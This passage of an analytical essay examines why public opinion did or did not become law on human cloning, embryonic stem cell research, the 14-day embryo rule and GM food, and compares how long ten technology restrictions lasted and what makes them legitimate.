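### Why the United States has no federal ban

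About nine in ten Americans oppose reproductive cloning, but the United States still has no federal law against it because of a dispute over whether the law should also cover research.

In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to make both kinds of cloning a crime. The Senate did not pass the bill, so the House voted again in February 2003. According to *Cloning*, a National Institutes of Health summary of the bills, members rejected an alternative that would have banned only reproductive cloning, by 237 to 164, and then passed the complete ban by 241 to 155. Supporters introduced the ban again in 2005, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of at least $1 million. That version also prohibited importing any product made from a cloned embryo, so American patients could not have received a treatment made that way abroad and shipped to the United States.

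President George W. Bush supported the complete ban. In a speech in April 2002 he argued that it was wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them, that the benefits of research cloning were highly speculative, and that a ban on births alone would be almost impossible to enforce. The enforcement argument had some force, because once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, the only remaining step would be an ordinary fertility procedure, which a doctor could carry out in private. Opponents of abortion also objected that a law against births alone would let scientists create cloned embryos and then forbid anyone to let them develop.

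Most Democratic leaders in the Senate, the biotechnology industry and some Republicans, including Orrin Hatch, who opposed abortion, wanted to ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning. Neither side could find the 60 votes usually needed to pass a disputed bill in the Senate. Each side also had good reason to prefer no law to the other's, because research cloning was imminent and reproductive cloning was not. Almost everyone wanted to ban cloned babies, which gave both sides something to bargain with, but neither would settle for a law that did only that.

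By April 2006 thirteen US states prohibited reproductive cloning, and six of them also prohibited research cloning, while California and New Jersey explicitly allowed research cloning. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, has said since 2001 that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission. Some legal scholars doubt that it has this power, because it would have to treat a cloned embryo as a drug.

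Bush's Council on Bioethics, made up of scientists, doctors, lawyers and philosophers, was also divided. In June 2002 it seemed to favour allowing research cloning under regulation, by nine votes to eight. Two of the nine then switched to supporting a moratorium to allow more time for discussion, though both said they had no ethical objection to the research, so the council's July report recommended a four-year moratorium by ten votes to seven. Newspapers reported this as a defeat for research cloning, although most of the voting members thought it ethically acceptable.

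### The same dispute at the United Nations

The United Nations began work on a treaty against reproductive cloning in December 2001, and almost every government supported the aim. Costa Rica, the United States, Italy, Spain and about forty other countries wanted the treaty to ban all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted it to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about cloning for research.

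In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the question for two years. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists Belgium, Britain and China as voting for the delay and the United States and Costa Rica as voting against it. Countries that wanted to protect research evidently preferred no treaty to a complete ban, as their counterparts in the Senate did.

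The General Assembly returned to the subject a year later, but by then governments had given up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 it adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so well under half the members voted in favour. The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning to the extent that they are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It is not binding, and governments disagreed about what it meant. According to the United Nations press record (2005), Britain voted against it because the words "human life" could imply a ban on research cloning. South Africa, which abstained, said research cloning aimed to protect human life and was therefore consistent with the declaration.

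Singapore's delegate said that support for banning reproductive cloning was still unanimous and complained that others had "hijacked" the initiative. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group that had refused any mention of human life. Norway voted no because the declaration lacked a consensus, although Norwegian law prohibited both kinds of cloning. China, India, South Korea, Britain and Japan said that the declaration would not change their policies or laws.

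### Did the public oppose research cloning?

Research cloning comes closest to the pattern of GM crops, with scientists in favour and the public opposed. The National Academies panel that wanted to ban reproductive cloning also wanted research cloning to continue. Gallup's *"Cloning" Humans Is a Turn Off to Most Americans* (2002) reported that 61% of 1,012 adults polled by telephone that May opposed "cloning of human embryos for use in medical research" and 34% supported it. Opposition was about 60% among Republicans, Democrats and independents alike. The House therefore seemed to be voting with the public, and the Senate was blocking a popular ban that most scientific bodies opposed.

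But the answer depended heavily on the question. In the same Gallup poll, 59% supported cloning human organs for transplants, 51% supported cloning adult cells for research, and 52% thought research with stem cells from human embryos was morally acceptable. *Public opinion on medical technologies derived from stem cell research*, a table of poll results from the US government's National Science Foundation, includes a question that described "therapeutic cloning" as a way to search for cures and asked whether research on it should be allowed. 59% said yes and 35% said no.

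The two polls may have been taken a year or more apart, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point difference. The questions describe the same research in different terms. Gallup's mentions cloning and embryos and gives "medical research" as the purpose, while the other mentions cures and disabilities and does not mention embryos. A respondent who wants cures and dislikes destroying embryos could honestly answer yes to one and no to the other.

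Other differences between polls reflect a real preference. In August 2001 Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* asked whether the federal government should fund research on stem cells from three kinds of embryo.

| Source of the embryos (US, August 2001) | Fund | Do not fund |
|---|---|---|
| Left over and due to be discarded | 55% | 40% |
| Created for research | 46% | 49% |
| Cloned from human cells | 28% | 66% |

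Here the questions describe different things, so the 27-point fall in support from discarded to cloned embryos is some evidence of what people objected to. Many would accept using an embryo that a clinic would otherwise throw away but not creating one for the purpose, and cloning increased the opposition.

Campaigners on both sides cited polls that supported their position. Levin (2008), a conservative writer on bioethics, notes that a coalition of research supporters said seven in ten Americans wanted to lift the limits on public funding, while the Catholic bishops cited a poll in which six in ten opposed such funding altogether. He attributes the difference to polls that ask a single yes-or-no question. Matthew Nisbet, then a communication researcher at Ohio State University, reviewed more than 150 American polls in *Public opinion about stem cell research and human cloning* (2004). According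 to Ohio State University's *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided* (2004), he concluded that people knew little about the science or the policy, so their opinions had not settled and a campaign could move them either way.

Some people were unsure what they were being asked about. When Gallup called back respondents to a 2004 poll on cloning, a 73-year-old woman first asked whether the question was about stem cell research. Opposition to cloning babies stayed near 90% however pollsters worded the question, so wording mattered much less where people had already made up their minds. The safest conclusion is that the American public was uneasy and divided about research cloning, and that a majority favored a ban only when pollsters described it in certain ways.

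### Stem cell research had majority support

Embryonic stem cell research often does not fit the pattern, because the law was stricter than the public wanted. The European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer found that 63% of Europeans approved of the research, compared with 27% who supported GM food. Approval was conditional on adequate oversight, so most Europeans wanted regulation but not a ban. Non-religious people were more supportive than religious people, but a country's main religion did not determine its level of support. Pincock's *More Europeans back biotech* reports that in the 2005 survey, 66% approved in largely Catholic Italy and 54% in Germany, both of which had some of the strictest laws in Europe.

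American support was weaker but usually outweighed opposition. Pew Research Center's *Public Makes Distinctions on Genetic Research* (2002) found that half of those who had been following the issue favoured government funding for stem cell research and 35% opposed it. The opponents included the Catholic bishops and many evangelical Protestants, who regard destroying an embryo as killing a human being. They cared far more about the issue than the average supporter did and were an important part of Bush's coalition.

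Federal limits on embryo research began long before human embryonic stem cells were isolated. Rules from the 1970s required a special ethics board to review any federally funded research on human fertilisation outside the body. The government dissolved the board in 1980 and never appointed another, so nobody could get approval. This *de facto* moratorium lasted until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. In 1996 Congress added a clause to the health budget, known as the Dickey Amendment, that forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has renewed it every year since. It does not apply to privately funded work.

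On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. The government would fund research on embryonic stem cells for the first time, but only on lines (self-renewing cultures, each grown from one embryo) that already existed, so as not to encourage anyone to destroy more embryos. The administration spoke of more than 60 lines, but only about 20 turned out to be usable. Scientists who wanted to study newer lines had to find other money and often had to keep separate equipment, so that no federal grant paid for any of that work.

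On 2 November 2004, the day Bush won re-election, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. The money could fund research cloning but not reproductive cloning. Supporters vastly outspent opponents, and their advertisements featured patients who hoped for cures, a message that had already done well in polls. Still, a clear majority voted to fund research that the president was restricting. In 2020, when the money was running out, voters chose to fund it again, by 51% to 49%.

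In May 2005 the House voted 238 to 194 for a bill to fund research on newer stem cell lines, as long as they came from embryos that fertility clinics would otherwise discard. The Senate passed it 63 to 37 in July 2006, and Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and the House vote of 235 to 193 fell 51 short. Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and Bush vetoed that too. The president's veto is what political scientists call a veto point, a place where one actor can block a decision. It meant a committed minority could keep the limits in place even after losing in both chambers.

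For the same reason, the restriction ended soon after the president who imposed it left office. Barack Obama lifted the 2001 limits by executive order on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. New NIH rules then allowed funding for lines from leftover embryos, but not from embryos that scientists had cloned or created for research. This was almost exactly the distinction people had made in the 2001 Gallup poll. In 2010 a judge stopped the funding on the ground that it violated the Dickey Amendment, but an appeals court let it resume within weeks and later ruled for the government.

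### Italy's empty polling stations

In February 2004 the Italian parliament passed Law 40, which banned all human cloning and any research that harms embryos, and tightly limited fertility treatment. Opponents, led by the small Radical Party, collected enough signatures for a June 2005 referendum on repealing parts of the law, including the research ban.

Most of those who voted wanted repeal, including almost nine in ten on the research question. But only about 26% of the electorate took part in the June vote, which needed a turnout of more than half to be valid. The head of the Italian bishops' conference had urged Catholics to stay at home, which was a more effective way to save the law than voting to keep it. Other people abstained because they were not interested or found the questions too technical. The Eurobarometer that found 66% of Italians in favour of the research took place only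 a few months later, so many supporters must also have stayed at home because they did not care enough about the issue to vote.

The courts have since removed much of Law 40, including the ban on using donated eggs and sperm and a rule that doctors could create no more than three embryos at a time. The research ban remains in force. The European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 2015, and in 2016 Italy's constitutional court left the matter to parliament, which has not changed the ban.

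### Stem cells without embryos

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reprogrammed mouse skin cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. Their group did the same with human cells in November 2007, as did an American group led by James Thomson, who had isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists could now make stem cells that matched a patient without using an egg or an embryo.

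Reprogramming removed most of the practical reasons for research cloning, which had made little progress. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, had announced in 2004 and 2005 that his team had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but his university found that he had fabricated the results. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, said in November 2007 that he was giving up plans to clone human embryos and would work on reprogrammed cells instead. A team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, but by then few laboratories needed them. Countries that had banned research cloning lost much less than supporters of the research had feared.

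Supporters of Bush's limits said that the discovery of reprogramming had proved them right. Thomson disagreed, pointing out that his work on reprogramming had depended on what scientists had learned from embryonic cells. Reprogramming reduced the limits' harm to research but did not end it, because scientists still use embryonic cells. Of two small Parkinson's disease trials published in 2025, the one in Kyoto transplanted cells made by reprogramming, and the one in North America used cells grown from an embryonic line.

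It probably also made the argument much less heated, since patients no longer had to hope for a change in the law. American opinion shifted only a little. In May 2026, Gallup found that 59% thought embryonic stem cell research was morally acceptable, seven points more than in 2002.

### The 14-day limit

Many countries that allow embryo research forbid scientists to grow an embryo for more than 14 days. In Britain, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984 and Parliament made it law in 1990. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) gives the exact limit as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever is earlier. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and after it appears an embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit gave people who were uneasy about embryo research a firm boundary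 while legally permitting the work scientists wanted to do.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab had no practical effect for decades, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for more than about seven days (Greely 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). Then in 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule, and scientists began to ask for more time. Between two and four weeks the embryo begins to form its organs, and many miscarriages and birth defects may originate in this period. Researchers can rarely obtain embryos of that age from miscarriages or abortions, so Greely proposed allowing research up to four or five weeks.

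Expert bodies have moved steadily towards extending the 14-day limit on human embryo research. *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021) reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its 14-day limit in May 2021. The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended doubling the legal limit to 28 days. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended an extension in 2024. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, proposed a maximum of 30 days. Under its plan, the HFEA would set an enforceable time limit in the licence of each project that goes beyond 14 days.

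The public has shown little demand for extending the 14-day limit on embryo research. Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy in February 2026 for Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026). On average, 46% supported using human embryos in research on congenital disease and 20% opposed it. Ipsos then asked supporters and neutral respondents about the 14-day limit. Between 46% and 56% of them said it was about right, and between 10% and 19% said it was too short. Ipsos did not ask opponents, who are unlikely to want a longer limit, so the share of the whole public that finds the limit too short is probably between 6% and 13%.

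Yet when Ipsos offered the same people a list of reasons for extending the limit to 28 days, between 37% and 47% agreed that new treatments for congenital disease would justify it, and only 7% to 11% said no reason would. The list named several benefits and no drawbacks, so it probably made an extension look more popular than it is, much as the "therapeutic cloning" question did. The trust, a British charity that campaigns for wider access to fertility treatment, concluded that advocates need to make their case more clearly. Between 23% and 30% had no opinion on the limit.

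Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggests that it may have been only a symbol of what the public would accept. In her account, scientists agreed to the limit when they could not reach it and want to move it now that they can. She adds that scientists themselves are making the promises about cures, and that their earlier promises about embryonic stem cells look exaggerated. Norah Fogarty, who studies embryos at King's College London, supports the Nuffield proposal but agrees that the limit is an ethical question for society to decide. The council consulted the public, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people, and says its safeguards reflect what participants asked for.

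So far no extension has become law in Britain or the Netherlands. British ministers would have to ask Parliament to amend the 1990 Act. Neither of the two bills that the HFEA's chief executive highlighted in the government's 2026 programme was about embryo research.

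## When does public demand become law, and when does the law last?

In the late 1990s Americans were eating the same GM soya and maize that many Europeans wanted to keep out. In a January 1999 *Time* poll, 81% of Americans wanted compulsory labels on GM food, and only a minority thought it safe. Yet the United States never had a moratorium, and by the end of 1999 about 60% of the food in its grocery stores came at least partly from GM seeds. The crops, the companies and most of the scientific advice were the same on both sides of the Atlantic but the laws differed, so the comparison is close to a controlled experiment.

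### Why Europe stopped GM food and America didn't

The control is imperfect because Americans and Europeans did not care equally about GM food. In *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* (2001), the political scientist David Vogel compared polls showing that, by the late 1990s, 14% of Americans considered genetic modification a serious risk in food, compared with 39% of people in Britain, 50% in Germany and 69% in Austria. In August 1999 only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets were selling GM food, so someone could tell a pollster that it was unsafe and still buy it every week without knowing. The issue had low salience in the United States, so politicians could ignore it at little political risk.

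Europeans were paying attention to GM food largely because of BSE. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29% to 40%. Monsanto tried to win people over with a $1.6 million advertising campaign in Britain and France, but the share of British consumers with a negative view rose from 44% to 51% during the campaign.

America had food and farming scares as well. In May 1999 researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had cleared only for animals, in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products. Members of Congress held hearings and introduced a labelling bill, but no restriction followed, so a scare is evidently not enough to produce one. The StarLink scare did not destroy trust as the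 European one had, perhaps because Europeans had just learned that officials had been wrong to call beef safe, whereas American regulators were enforcing a limit that they had set themselves.

A lasting difference in national temperament is a less convincing explanation. Vogel points out that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. In 1989 public alarm drove Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, off the American market, though there was little evidence that it endangered consumers. In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel argued that since about 1990 Europeans had found risks politically unacceptable more often than Americans had. He gave policymakers' preferences as a second explanation.

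Those preferences affected the rules from the start. The Commission's environment department drafted the EU's 1990 directive over the objections of its research department. In the 1980s, a White House working group decided that existing US laws were sufficient and that regulators should judge the finished product, not the method used to make it. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted new procedures and lost. As a result, a company in Europe could not sell a GM crop until governments approved it, while a company in America faced far fewer obstacles. Veto points, the stages at which a decision can be blocked, make existing rules harder to change, though political scientists often treat them as obstacles to regulation. A blocked decision in Brussels therefore kept GM crops off the market, while a blocked bill in Washington left them on sale.

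Europe's structure also let the strictest countries push the others toward stricter rules, which Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, calls ratcheting up. One government could restrict GM products on its own, which threatened to break up the single market. Governments friendlier to the technology thought a breakup would be worse for them than strict rules, so they accepted strict rules for everyone. American states had much less room to act alone.

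Bernauer also found that European campaigners had divided the food industry. Supermarkets and food manufacturers had brands to protect and little to gain from GM ingredients. He cites an estimate that even if every farmer in the world had switched to GM crops, prices would have fallen by at most 4.9% for maize and 1.7% for soya. Food companies therefore began to support stricter rules, and the seed companies lost their allies. In the United States, farmers, food companies and seed companies mostly stayed together. Bernauer and Erika Meins make the same case in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003). Kurzer and Cooper (2007), in *Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets*, also emphasise shoppers, who closed the market by refusing to buy GM food while the Commission was trying to open it.

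Vogel and Bernauer both reject American officials' suspicion that Europe was protecting its farmers. Europe grew hardly any soya, its livestock farmers wanted cheap feed, and the main French farmers' union supported GM maize. *Seeds, food and trade wars* is more sceptical about the role of the public, at least in the WTO case, and suggests that interest groups probably stoked the dispute. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why similar groups had so much less success in America.

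### How Americans got a label

Labelling is the mildest and most popular restriction, but Americans still struggled to get it. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops. A September poll found 61% in favour and 25% against. Seed and food companies then spent about $45 million opposing it, roughly five times what its supporters spent. Their advertisements warned of higher grocery bills and attacked the measure's many exemptions. The board of the AAAS also opposed compulsory labels, saying they would mislead and alarm consumers. By late October the poll found 44% in favour and 42% against, and the measure lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. Similar measures lost narrowly in Washington state in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, where the margin was 837 votes.

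Polls that found 80% support for labelling did not mention a price. Once the campaign had attached a price to the label, whether or not it was accurate, support in the poll fell by more than a quarter from its early level.

Vermont, with about 626,000 people, succeeded where California had failed. Its legislature passed a labelling law in April 2014 by large majorities, so the companies had no statewide vote to fight. The law took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies did not want separate packaging for one small state, and Campbell and General Mills said they would label their products nationwide. Bernauer had predicted in 2003 that strict rules might spread across America this way, though he expected a large state to start it.

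The industry had meanwhile asked Congress for a single national rule. On 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect, Barack Obama signed a law that overrode it and barred states from requiring their own labels. Companies could disclose GM ingredients in words, with a symbol, or with a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture chose the unfamiliar word "bioengineered" for the label and exempted refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA, such as most sugar and oil. Companies had to comply from January 2022. In October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had been wrong to exempt these refined ingredients, which European law had required companies to label since 2004.

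### How often do majorities get their way?

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. The two usually moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the subject was salient. They found that opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, but warned against concluding that American government was generally responsive. Going by these findings, policy action on GM food was unlikely in America, because public doubts lasted but the subject was never salient enough.

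Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2014, that the opinions of people on middle incomes had almost no independent influence on policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several influences matters when the others stay the same. On its own, the opinion of people on middle incomes predicted policy well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added the opinions of affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and the positions of interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Several journalists concluded that America was an oligarchy.

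Bashir (2015) showed that the method could easily have produced this near-zero estimate for middle-income Americans by mistake. Middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often that it is hard to separate their influence with a regression. He simulated data with the same level of agreement and a true coefficient of 0.4 for the middle group, then ran a regression like the original. In more than a fifth of the runs, the estimate for the middle group was essentially zero.

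Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the middle class and the affluent wanted the same thing on 89.6% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where the two groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent.

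The critics are probably right that 0.03 is far too low. But neither side measured expertise, and a high income does not make someone an expert, so these studies cannot show who wins when the public disagrees with scientists. They are better evidence of how hard it is to change policy. In Bashir's analysis of the data, changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened 47% of the time, compared with 23% for changes that neither income group favoured. Restricting a technology that is already on sale is a change, so even a very large majority should expect to fail about half the time. Where the law forbids a technology until someone approves it, the difficulty of changing policy favours restriction.

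### Unease without a ban

People remember the campaigns that won, so the famous restrictions are a biased sample. Campaigns against animal research and pesticides had wide public sympathy and mostly failed. About 1.17 million Europeans signed a petition asking the European Commission to end animal experiments, and in 2015 it declined. In 2022, 79% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on animal experiments. More than a million Europeans petitioned against glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, but the Commission renewed its approval in 2017 and renewed it again in 2023 for ten years. In 2021, 61% of Swiss voters rejected a ban on synthetic pesticides.

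Campaigners did win a narrower ban, and since March 2013 the EU has prohibited the sale of cosmetics that companies have tested on animals. The public and the suffering were the same as in drug testing, but a shopper can do without a new face cream more easily than a patient can do without a new drug. Cosmetics companies also had thousands of existing ingredients and could use other tests for some purposes. Fear or disapproval seems to become law more easily when the law takes away little that people want.

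Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases in which protest might have helped to restrain a technology, and spent two to five hours on each. He estimated that protest raised the probability of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are one researcher's guesses, as he acknowledges. Even if they are accurate, they do not show how likely a new campaign is to succeed, because he did not count the movements that failed.

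Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Comparing precaution in the US and Europe* describes a view among leading scholars that the two did a "flip-flop", and Europe became the more cautious after 1990. GM food and hormones in beef fit that account, but blood donation does not, because in 1999 American regulators told blood banks to turn away people who had spent six months in Britain during the BSE epidemic.

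### The public as a thermostat

Once a restriction is law, people may stop demanding it without changing their minds about the technology. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. His model is

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the demand for more. Suppose people want a strictness of 7 on a scale of 10 and the law stands at 3. R is 4, so they want the law to be much stricter. If legislators raise the law to 8, R becomes −1 and the public wants it slightly looser, although its preferred level is still 7. R can also change when nobody touches the law. If an energy crisis lowers the preferred level from 7 to 4 while the law remains at 8, R becomes −4.

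The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure preferences and laws on the same scale. Wlezien tested the direction of the effect with surveys from the 1970s to 1991. They asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. He subtracted the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" and compared the result with the budget. When Congress raised spending, demand for more fell, both for defence and for the social programmes as a group.

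Applying the model to technology is an extrapolation, because a budget changes every year but a ban may not change for decades. The model also depends on the public noticing what the government does. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Stuart Soroka, who has worked with Wlezien on the model, calls it a mystery that an often uninformed public still responds sensibly as a whole. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think the model fits issues that divide the parties. On other issues, such as those where a society's values are shifting, they expect opinion to follow a long-term trend instead.

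The model still helps to explain why European opposition to GM food went quiet. The Eurobarometer question about whether GM food should be encouraged is closer to a measure of P*, and the answers had not softened by 2010. Protest and worry are closer to R, and both had faded by 2019. The model predicts this pattern if the 2003 law gave people roughly what they wanted. A government that mistook the quiet for acceptance and abolished the rules might bring the demand back. The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited plants is less likely to do so if, as the 2010 survey suggests, people want less strict rules for those plants. It is too early to know how they will react.

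R does not determine what governments do. Germany, for example, closed its last reactors against majority opinion. Whether a law lasts also depends on who can repeal it and how much they want to.

### Ten restrictions compared

The limits on stem cell funding are the only restrictions in the table supported by a committed minority rather than a clear majority. The entries on expert opinion are most certain for GM food. Those for nuclear power rely mainly on American surveys, and those for cloning and stem cells rely on the positions of scientific bodies. All durations run to December 2026 unless the law has an end date.

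| Restriction | Most experts in favour? | Visible benefits lost | Substitutes | Who gained | How hard to repeal | Outside shocks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, EU (1999) | No | Few | Other crops, imported feed | Organic farmers, GM-free brands | Very hard | BSE, WTO ruling | 27 years, in force |
| Gene-edited plants, EU (2018) | No | Few so far | Conventional breeding | Organic farmers | Very hard | None clear | 10 years, until a looser law applies in 2028 |
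| Nuclear power, Austria (1978) | No | Few, as the plant never opened | Hydropower, imports | No obvious group | Very hard | Chernobyl, 2022 gas crisis | 48 years, in force |
| Nuclear phase-out, Sweden (1980) | No | Large | Few on that scale | Renewable energy firms | Ordinary vote | Chernobyl | 30 years, until parliament allowed new reactors |
| Nuclear power, Italy (1987) | No | Moderate | Imported gas and electricity | Gas suppliers | Ordinary vote | Chernobyl, Fukushima, 2022 gas crisis | 39 years with a break around 2010, until a new law |
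| Nuclear power, Germany (2002) | No | Large | Coal, gas, renewables | Renewable energy firms | Ordinary vote, but owners are dismantling the plants | Fukushima, 2022 gas crisis | 24 years, in force |
| New reactors, California (1976) | No | Few | Gas, renewables | Gas and renewable energy firms | Ordinary vote | Three Mile Island, power shortages | 50 years, in force |
| Stem cell funding, US (2001) | No | Hoped-for cures | Private and state money | No obvious group | Easy, by presidential order | Reprogrammed cells | 7½ years, until a new president lifted it |
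| Cloned babies, many countries (from the 1990s) | Yes | None | Other fertility treatment | No obvious group | Ordinary vote in most countries | None | Over 25 years in several countries, in force |
| GM labels, Vermont (2016) | No | None | Later, a weaker national label | Organic brands | Easy for Congress to override | None | 4 weeks, until a federal law |

Expert support may help a restriction last. Nobody has seriously tried to repeal a ban on cloned babies, the only restriction in the table that most experts clearly favoured. But experts did not favour Austria's ban on nuclear power or California's ban on new reactors, and those have lasted longer than most of the cloning bans.

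A restriction seems more likely to last if people give up little that they can see. Austrians never used electricity from Zwentendorf, and European farmers had planted few GM crops when ministers blocked new ones. In 2022 California kept its ban on new reactors but extended the life of its one remaining plant. Germany is the main counterexample, since it gave up working reactors during an energy crisis, but the Greens were in government and compensation had given the owners less reason to fight. Vermont's GM labeling law is also an exception. It took nothing from shoppers but lasted only four weeks, because the companies that bore the cost could go to Congress.

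A substitute can make a restriction easier to live with, as hydropower did in Austria, but it does not guarantee that the restriction will last. Obama lifted Bush's limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research sixteen months after scientists announced that they could reprogram ordinary human cells into stem cells.

Economists often expect a regulation to last when it benefits a well-organised group. Organic farmers are one such group for the EU's GM rules, which they still defend. Austria's ban benefits no comparable group. Organic food brands stood to gain from Vermont's law, but larger food companies stood to lose.

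How hard a law is to repeal explains the extreme cases well. One signature ended the funding limits, while Austria's ban is in a constitutional law. But California could repeal its moratorium by an ordinary vote and has kept it for 50 years, though other states have dropped similar laws. Loosening the EU's rules on gene-edited plants took the same broad majority that loosening its rules on older GM crops would, and supporters barely reached it, so a high threshold protects a law only while enough governments want to keep it.

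Outside shocks can strengthen or weaken the case for a restriction. Chernobyl strengthened the case against nuclear power, and the gas crisis of 2022 weakened it, though not enough to change the law in Austria or Germany.

### How little ten cases can show

The table lists six features that might explain why a restriction lasts. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 64 ways, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Filling in the six columns by coin toss would give about an even chance that at least one column matched the outcome, or its exact opposite, in eight or more of the ten cases. A pattern of that strength in the real table would therefore be weak evidence.

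The cases are not independent either. Chernobyl affected all the European nuclear disputes, and the two EU restrictions on crops share the same institutions and many of the same campaigners. Hindsight may also have biased the judgements in the table, because it is easier to call the lost benefits "large" when one knows that a government later wanted them back. Five of the restrictions have no end date, so their full lifespans are unknown. Sweden's phase-out, for example, had lasted 29 years by 2009, but parliament abandoned it the next year.

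## Is a restriction legitimate if most experts think it mistaken?

A restriction is legitimate if the government had the right to impose it and people have a duty to comply, including those who disagree. A law can meet that standard and still be mistaken. For example, people pay taxes they think are too high, and courts enforce jury verdicts that some of the lawyers present think are wrong. If most scientists think a restriction is mistaken, that counts against it but doesn't settle whether it is legitimate.

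In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced that duty to two sources, which he found in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In his account, a law has input legitimacy if it comes from the preferences of the people it governs, because in obeying it they obey themselves. It has output legitimacy if it serves their common interest by solving problems they could not solve alone or through the market. Austria's ban on nuclear power rests mainly on input legitimacy, since voters rejected the Zwentendorf plant and parliament then passed the ban it believed they wanted. Bans on reproductive cloning have a strong claim to output legitimacy because they protect women and children from a dangerous procedure, and they would have that claim even where nobody had asked the voters.

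Another political scientist, Vivien Schmidt, pointed out that this leaves out everything between the public's demand and the finished law. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, used the term throughput legitimacy for the quality of that process: whether it works efficiently, officials answer for their decisions, citizens can see how those decisions were made, and organised groups get a hearing. The European halt on GM approvals in 1999 did badly by this standard. No legislature voted for it, and the EU later denied that it had existed. The 2003 rules were strict, but Parliament and the national governments had passed them openly, and companies could read what they had to do. In a later article, Schmidt added that people notice bad procedure more than good, and that a corrupt or incompetent process discredits the rest.

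Experts who call a restriction mistaken are mostly objecting to its results, because they think it harms people more than it protects them. Whether their judgment should override a majority's depends on why the two groups disagree.

### The case for insulating the experts

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made an influential case for keeping public fear out of risk decisions in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples came from a case he had heard about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The companies responsible had cleaned up most of it, and the remaining dispute was over spending $9.3 million to burn the last of the contaminated soil. Burning it would have raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the dirt from 70 to 245, but no children played there because the site was a swamp.

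Breyer thought such results came from a vicious circle. The public becomes frightened of a hazard, and Congress responds with rigid laws. Regulators have to fill gaps in the science with guesses, and they choose cautious ones, which produce alarming figures that frighten the public again. He thought the money spent this way would save more lives elsewhere. He proposed a small corps of career officials, with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics, who would compare risks and shift effort to the worst ones.

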